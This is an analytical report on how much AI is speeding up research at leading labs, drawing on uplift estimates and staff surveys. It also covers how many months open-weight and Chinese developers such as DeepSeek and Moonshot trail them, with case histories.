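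The estimate is more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. If AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines with AI as without it, with a wide margin of error. Applying that factor to Anthropic reduces the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise in output, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times its old level, and output then more than tripled in six months.

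Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a colleague redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula converts that to an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from AI's help with code alone. Help with other tasks would raise the uplift further. If AI made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

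With Greenblatt's exponent, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up overall research by a factor of only about 1.8. So Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI.

### What the staff report

Anthropic's surveys of its staff give higher figures. In March 2026 the median answer was that AI had raised a person's output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one in which technical employees got no help from AI but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely.

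METR had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to support the claim that there was very little risk of its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, framed its questions badly and offered too few possible answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation, since AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do all of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the Risk Report relied partly on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability.

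The gains reported in METR's own survey (METR, 2026) depended heavily on whether the question was about speed or value. Participants reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR doubts that the true gains were this large.

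The October figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The rise since March may be more informative than either number. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion both times, the uplift tripled in seven months. Tripling Kwa's spring figure of 2.5 would give 7.5 in October, within Cotra's range of 4 to 9 and somewhat below the 10 that Cotra considers necessary. But the two surveys did not ask the same question in the same way, so this agreement could easily be luck.

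### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version that METR read was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

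The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its November share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

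A difference in baselines favours Anthropic's more cautious wording. METR's comparison uses the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which METR says may have been unusually slow for the company, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace. Progress at twice a slow average could be less than twice the earlier peak.

It is also unclear whether reporting rapid progress served Anthropic's commercial interests. The company was preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and investors like rapid progress. But its chief executive had just urged the industry to slow down, so a report that the company had doubled its pace was also awkward.

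### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published data on how much AI its researchers use. According to dprkay, who read the numbers off a graph, daily spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile seems to have doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500. Over 250 working days that would be $1.9 million per researcher. If the figure is based on customer prices, OpenAI's real cost may be much lower, and dprkay guesses a tenth. Even then, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

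These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much they achieve with it, so they can't confirm METR's result. They do show what a smaller developer would pay to work the same way. Ten researchers would use AI worth $19 million a year at customer prices, about a seventh of the cost of one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but it would pay customer prices for models that the largest developers run at cost, and it would not have access to their unreleased models.

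OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, but the company may have been catching up after two years of difficulty with large training runs. The internal time horizons that Naam reports for OpenAI and Google are far shorter than their models' ECI scores would suggest. This is a reason not to assume that useful research ability is growing as fast as benchmark scores, though it doesn't show how fast either company is speeding up.

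### Extrapolations and the forecasters' record

If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the present acceleration will continue. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data on the share of its research that AI does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

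The staff surveys allow a rough check of whether the acceleration is compounding. With β at 0.4, sustaining the doubled pace requires labour uplift to grow about 3.5-fold every seven months. Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff tripled between March and October, which is about enough to sustain the faster pace but not to increase it. With β at 0.2, uplift would need to grow only 1.9-fold, and progress would still be accelerating. Cotra's extrapolation therefore depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

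Self-sustaining growth looks less likely under the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived. They estimated that each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. Between April and November, Anthropic's best score rose by about 16 points. A tripling of uplift over 16 points is 7% per point, about half of what the condition requires, and the increase in research effort would be smaller still because labour is only one part of it. This calculation assumes that AECI and ECI points are equal, and it leaves out the additional feedback from revenue. Anthropic could also keep moving fast without meeting the condition, as long as it keeps adding compute.

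The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its timelines on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast is not independent support for Cotra's extrapolation. Both would weaken if METR's figure turned out to be 1.3 instead of 2.

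Dismissing such forecasts as hype has not worked well recently. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. If METR is right, forecasts of the acceleration itself were also too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

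This record is a good reason to expect benchmark scores to keep rising quickly. It is weaker evidence that AI will soon replace the best researchers, because the models have improved most on tasks with checkable answers and still did badly in November on research tasks that need judgement. For forecasts of full automation in 2027 to be right, the models' judgement would have to improve about as fast as their benchmark scores have.

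## How far smaller developers trail the leaders

Measured lags give some idea of whether smaller developers have kept up as the largest ones sped up. In this section, "small" means having roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Nobody publishes a lag for that group, so the evidence comes from comparisons that only partly match it. Some researchers compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Others compare Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons overlap because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

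Open-weight and Chinese developers tend to have less compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But Amazon, a large company, released the open-weight model Ergo, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Having plenty of compute also doesn't guarantee that a developer will be among the leaders. Google trailed on ECI from February 2026 until October, when Gemini 4 Argon came within 3 points of the leaders, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

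### Looking backward and looking forward

A backward-looking lag is the time since the leaders first had a model as good as the follower's current best. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to match the leaders' current best model. The two are equal if both sides keep improving at the same steady pace. Researchers usually report the backward-looking lag because the forward-looking one requires a forecast.

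The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made two estimates of how far the Chinese start-up Moonshot trails the leaders. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, had a preliminary ECI score of about 155.5. That put it between two OpenAI models from February and March, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. But Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, with an estimated score of 161. Extrapolating Moonshot's own trend, scaling01 expected the company to reach that score in late December, 8.6 months after Mythos. The trend for all record-setting Chinese models gave a lag of 11 months.

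The backward-looking lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. On that date, the lag was 52 days.

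The gap in scores varies even more. The Chinese commentator 佘 reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the open-weight gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that six weeks later, after new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, the gap was back to 11 or 12 points. An average over several months is therefore more informative than a figure from the week of a big release.

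### The measured lags

Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models trailed the leading models, on average, from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the top-scoring model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older closed one. The average gap in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. Four months is therefore at the low end of what these data support.

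Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the first Chinese model that surpassed it. Open-weight models as a whole were only three months behind over almost the same period. This was partly because the rule for deciding when a model had caught up was more lenient, and probably also because Meta's Llama models kept the open-weight group closer to the frontier in the early years.

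The choice of tests can double the measured lag. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis from spring 2026 by the team that runs WeirdML, used 17 benchmarks and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each score threshold. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on.

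Lags also vary between domains. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months that summer, depending on the length of the task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on narrow tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attack result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. But the result fits Mantell and Stewart's report that open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks in Epoch AI's own work.

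| Comparison | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 | *how far behind are open models* |
| Open-weight and closed, private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 | *how far behind are open models* |
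| Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 | Barry |
| Open-weight and closed, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind on the same index in December. That is twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon has far more money than Moonshot.

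### Is the lag shrinking?

The best case for a shrinking lag comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides language models into generations and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. The lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models, measured from OpenAI's o1-preview. For models that work as agents, it was 4.8 months measured from Claude Opus 4.5, or 6 months measured from GPT-5.2. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation. In cybersecurity, AISI also found a narrower lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

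Other series show the lag growing. *how far behind are open models* found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's figure rose from three months to four.

Part of the disagreement arises because the leaders began releasing models faster. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 120 days in the reasoning generation and every 51 days in the agent generation. The 8.5-month wait therefore spanned about two releases, while the waits of 4.8 and 6 months spanned three or four. A follower can match a particular model sooner and still be more releases behind.

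The lag in months seems to have been roughly steady since early 2025. If the leaders are now improving faster, a steady lag means a growing gap in capability. Extrapolating a shrinking lag to zero has not produced accurate forecasts so far. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that a frontier-level open-weight model would come out on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on that day.

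### What a tenfold gap in compute predicts

These lags can be compared with those predicted by the earlier formula, $R = g^{L}$, if every new method reaches both developers at once. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, a threefold gap in compute gives a lag of 4 months, a tenfold gap about 8 months, and a 30-fold gap 12 months. If new methods took three months to reach the smaller developer, the lag for a tenfold gap would rise to almost 10 months.

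The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks matches this prediction well. The lag of 3 or 4 months on broad indices is about half as long, or less. That could mean small developers use their compute unusually well, but there are less flattering explanations.

Smaller developers may tune their models more heavily to well-known tests. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But the list included no tests of serious mathematics, and Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Kimi K3 also beats Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score, yet Cloutier and colleagues say their firm still prefers Fable for daily work.

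Private benchmarks can overstate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, which may have raised its models' scores. The true lag for a typical task is probably between the public and private figures. However, *How Far Behind Are Open Models* suggests the lag may be even longer for real work, because leading companies get more feedback from customers.

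The compute gap in a single training run may also be smaller than the tenfold gap in budgets. A lag of four months corresponds to a threefold gap in compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can put a larger share of it into one training run, and Anthropic's recent runs were smaller than outsiders had assumed.

Release dates can also understate the lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. The lead would be larger if measured from the end of training, unless followers wait just as long before releasing their models.

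Still, some followers do seem to get much more from their compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. Allowing for those points, Moonshot needed about seven times less compute for the same score, a bigger saving in six months than the sixfold gain that leading developers make in a year. (The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and one pair of models proves little.)

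### Three ways to make up for missing compute

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Any of these could close the gap only if it helped the small developer much more than the large one.

Of the three, only inventing better methods could take a small developer past the leaders. A shortage of compute may help, because it forces a developer to look for savings, and a risky idea that fails in a small training run wastes less money. DeepSeek, for example, invented a more memory-efficient form of attention and a method of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. 佘 reports that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains mainly to original changes in the model's architecture.

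But large developers can test more ideas, and they benefit more from methods whose savings grow with scale. They can also hire the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho therefore thinks that large developers probably innovate faster. As he acknowledges, some of these ideas did not need much compute to discover, which weakens the historical evidence.

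Copying can be quick even when the original developer reveals little. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months. The rival scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of o1, and Ho has heard that Anthropic needed about two weeks.

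Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. Even a developer that immediately understood a new method might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy what works. Large developers also read their rivals' papers, and open-weight models are especially easy to study. In the wider economy, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Ho admits that this figure is hard to compare with savings in compute, but it is not evidence of a tenfold effect.

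Distillation favours followers more clearly, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
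| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation saved several times the compute of pretraining on the science test, and hundreds of times or more on an easier mathematics test. The savings are smaller when measured across a broad range of abilities. The open-weight model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats a factor of six as an upper bound on the savings from distillation.

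Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might come to 100 billion tokens. But small models can't absorb all the knowledge in a large one, and distilled models often recall facts poorly. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model also has to learn from its own trial and error, which takes compute.

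Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, and concludes that small developers probably can't close the rest. This fits the measured lags fairly well. If distillation saves a factor of three, a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, and the predicted lag falls from 8 months to about 4. So Ho can be right that small developers won't catch up, even though they trail by less than their compute alone would suggest.

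The main evidence against Ho is that followers have kept up for longer than the compute gap seemed to allow. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert calls it "surprising" that the closed models' margin did not grow. SemiAnalysis also found that followers are catching up faster, which suggests that they are getting better at copying. However, the lag should stay constant if the ratio of leaders' compute to followers' compute does, and Ho tentatively guesses that this ratio has changed little. He thinks it could grow over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. He also says that his evidence is limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could prove him wrong.

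Events in 2026 did not settle whether Chinese AI progress had depended on distillation. American developers strengthened their defences against it, and for about two months no Chinese company released a notable flagship model, which critics took as a sign of dependence. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 presents as a counterexample. But Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences improved, and a two-month gap between major models is too ordinary to support the critics.

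### Access to the strongest models

Distillation and most kinds of copying require the leader to release something. If AI does a growing share of AI research, it also matters which models a developer's own researchers can use. Ho calls this a "wildcard" that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, scaling01 notes. In April, Anthropic gave access to selected cybersecurity defenders so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. The public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on 9 June, three and a half months after the staff got Mythos. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable skill at writing cyberattacks, arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer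 and colleagues, 2026).

There was a similar gap in November, when Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 7 points above Fable 5.2 on the company's own index. That is about three months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, so a developer three months behind the best public model could be six months behind Anthropic's best internal model.

How much older models slow a follower depends on how quickly models are becoming more useful for research. Anthropic's staff reported that their labour uplift tripled in seven months. If uplift at other companies depends only on the age of their models, researchers with tools three months older get 1.6 times less uplift. Under Cotra's assumption that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, they would find new methods about 1.3 times more slowly, or 1.6 times more slowly if their tools were six months older. These estimates are only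 as reliable as the staff surveys they are based on.

Followers can use models other than the leaders' public ones, and a slightly weaker model may be enough for much of the work. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of writing fast code for AI chips, work that speeds up experiments. Leaders that hold models back also lose revenue that could buy more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic release models every few weeks, so neither can easily keep its best one private for long. But closed developers have another advantage in their users' feedback, which followers can't download. Lambert expects them to train models directly on that feedback, and considers this the first clear technical area in which they could dominate.

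A steady lag would grow if the leader's private models sped up its algorithmic progress and the resulting methods stayed secret. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and both start with effective compute growing 30-fold a year. The leader's private models then double the pace of its algorithmic progress, from sixfold to 36-fold a year, while the follower continues at sixfold. After a year, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 10-fold to 60-fold. The forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level, rises from 8 months to 14. If the follower could copy every new method at once, the lag would instead fall to about 5 months, because both would be moving faster.

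The usual measurements would be slow to reveal such a change. In the same example, the backward-looking lag rises only from 8 to 9.5 months, because the leader passed the follower's current level soon after it began to speed up. That increase is smaller than the differences between existing estimates. If the leader does not release its best models, published scores will not show even that much.

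## Case histories of smaller developers against larger ones

This section looks at five cases because average lags don't explain how a particular company caught up or fell behind. Four are small in different ways. DeepSeek and Moonshot have had much less compute and fewer staff than their American rivals. Anthropic started with less of everything than OpenAI had. A group of start-ups led by famous researchers has few people but plenty of money. Meta is included for contrast because it has plenty of both.

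### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before the US restricted exports, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. By January 2025 DeepSeek had about 150 employees, compared with about 1,700 at OpenAI the previous autumn.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek published scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training needed little compute.

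Progress across the field in the eight months between GPT-4o and R1 could explain much of DeepSeek's tenfold saving, so the saving doesn't prove that a clever team can cancel out a tenfold disadvantage. Eight months would bring a 3.3-fold saving if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or a 6.3-fold saving at the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year. That leaves a factor of between 1.6 and 3 for DeepSeek's own innovations, which is small compared with the uncertainty about o1. In early 2025, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency.

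DeepSeek invented some of its methods. One of them, multi-head latent attention, dates from 2024 and took a team several months to develop. According to Patel and colleagues, it cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text by about 93%. DeepSeek copied the general idea of a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Patel and colleagues believe that some of its training data came from OpenAI's models. They think DeepSeek caught up quickly because the first gains from reasoning took few resources, and they expected followers to need longer to match later ones.

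Reports that R1 was astonishingly cheap mixed up several costs:

| What the figure covers | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the base model, V3, into R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek |
| The same step, estimated from outside | About $1 million | Epoch AI |
| V3's official training run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| All servers used by DeepSeek and High-Flyer | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

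DeepSeek published the first figure in *Nature*, according to CTV News. The third comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which prices 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the idea that DeepSeek had built its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because the figure covered only the final training run, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek had already stated in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

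The $5.6 million figure is believable. Epoch AI calculates that V3 needed about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and that DeepSeek's chips ran at only 23% of their capacity, so the run was, if anything, expensive for a model of that design. But Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which it shared with High-Flyer. That many chips could supply the run's 2.8 million chip-hours in less than two and a half days, and the two companies could use them the rest of the time to run experiments, serve users or trade shares.

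The price of DeepSeek's R1 was a poor guide to its cost. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, but it drew little attention.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times as much as V3's. If training compute at the frontier grew fivefold a year, it grew about 8.5-fold in the 16 months between the two releases. Some of DeepSeek's effort went instead into reducing the compute needed to run the model. With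 a text of a million tokens, V4 needs only 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor did.

DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months on reasoning. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by the US government's NIST, estimates the lag at about eight months across a wider set of tests. NIST's estimate is probably more accurate, because developers choose which benchmark results to publish.

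By autumn, DeepSeek looked closer to the leading American developers. In September, its V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a broad set of test questions, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated the gap between the best Chinese and American models had shrunk to 3%, from 15% early in the year. Expressing a gap as a percentage of the score makes it look small when scores are near the top of a test. V4.1 Flash lost 14% more points than Anthropic's model (18.9 compared with 16.6). *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also came second in a cybersecurity ranking by Artificial Analysis in October.

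DeepSeek is no longer short of money by ordinary standards. High-Flyer paid for everything until 2026. In June DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in its first outside round, 40% of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). A second round in November reportedly raised another 105.5 billion yuan (almost $16 billion), at a valuation of about $92 billion according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The two rounds together would still cover only about seven months of Anthropic's recent spending on compute.

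AI helped train DeepSeek's R1 and V4, but there is little sign that it did much of the research. People designed the training process for both models, and AI supplied data. An early version of R1 wrote many of the 600,000 worked examples used to train the final one. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then used them to teach a single model.

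### Moonshot AI

Moonshot is about as old as DeepSeek but had no hedge fund to supply its chips. The researcher Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023. At the end of 2025, when it had roughly 300 staff, it raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion. Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital that year.

Moonshot saved experiment compute by building on others' published work. Its Kimi K2 model of July 2025 took most of its design from DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot trained the model with Muon, an optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest run on eight chips. Moonshot's own researchers had first worked out how to make Muon stable in large models. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4 and cited Moonshot's work, so each company did only part of the research. Hanson expected this kind of pooling to beat a project working alone, though larger developers can read the same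 papers.

Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, also owed a lot to its size. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and was by far the largest open-weight model. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first in a web page design contest. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published.

scaling01 doubts that these results reflect better methods. A remark by the head of Cursor, which makes a code editor, implies that Claude Opus and some of OpenAI's GPT models have around 1.5 trillion parameters, so Moonshot may have needed a larger model to beat them on some tests. Kimi K3 also takes more reasoning to reach an answer. A developer with few chips feels both costs when it serves users or runs AI researchers. (Parameter counts are only a rough guide here, since these models use a small part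 of the network for each token.)

If scaling01's trends continued, Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on ECI, where Moonshot's scores rise 13.8 points a year and Anthropic's rise 25, or 18 if Mythos Preview is excluded. OpenAI's ECI scores rise 14.3 points a year, so Moonshot has roughly kept pace with OpenAI while staying behind it. scaling01 trusts ECI more because Artificial Analysis's index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which Chinese developers have concentrated on.

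Timing probably helped Moonshot too. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in July, which would have made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Kimi K3.1 Pro also came close to the leaders only briefly, in October. Distillation may have contributed too, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. K3's ability to write fast code for AI chips could assist Moonshot's research on its next models, but it came too late to explain K3's own success.

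### Anthropic against OpenAI

Anthropic is the clearest example of a smaller developer catching up with a larger one. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, and Jared Kaplan, whose scaling law had guided the training of large models. Anthropic therefore began with much of OpenAI's knowledge, which a newcomer normally has to rediscover or buy.

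It was much smaller in every other respect. In mid-2023 it had about 160 staff and had raised roughly $1.5 billion. OpenAI had about 770 staff that November, and Microsoft had promised it some $13 billion. The companies' own statements show how quickly the gap in revenue closed afterwards:

| End of year | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | 20 |
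| 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | 6 |
| 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | 2.2 |

Starting from that 20-fold gap, with Anthropic growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.2-fold, the formula for overtaking under exponential growth gives 2.6 years, which would have been August 2026. It happened sooner. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, meaning that it tripled in a quarter, and that by spring Anthropic had caught up. (Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full and OpenAI counts only its share, so the true crossing may have come somewhat later.)

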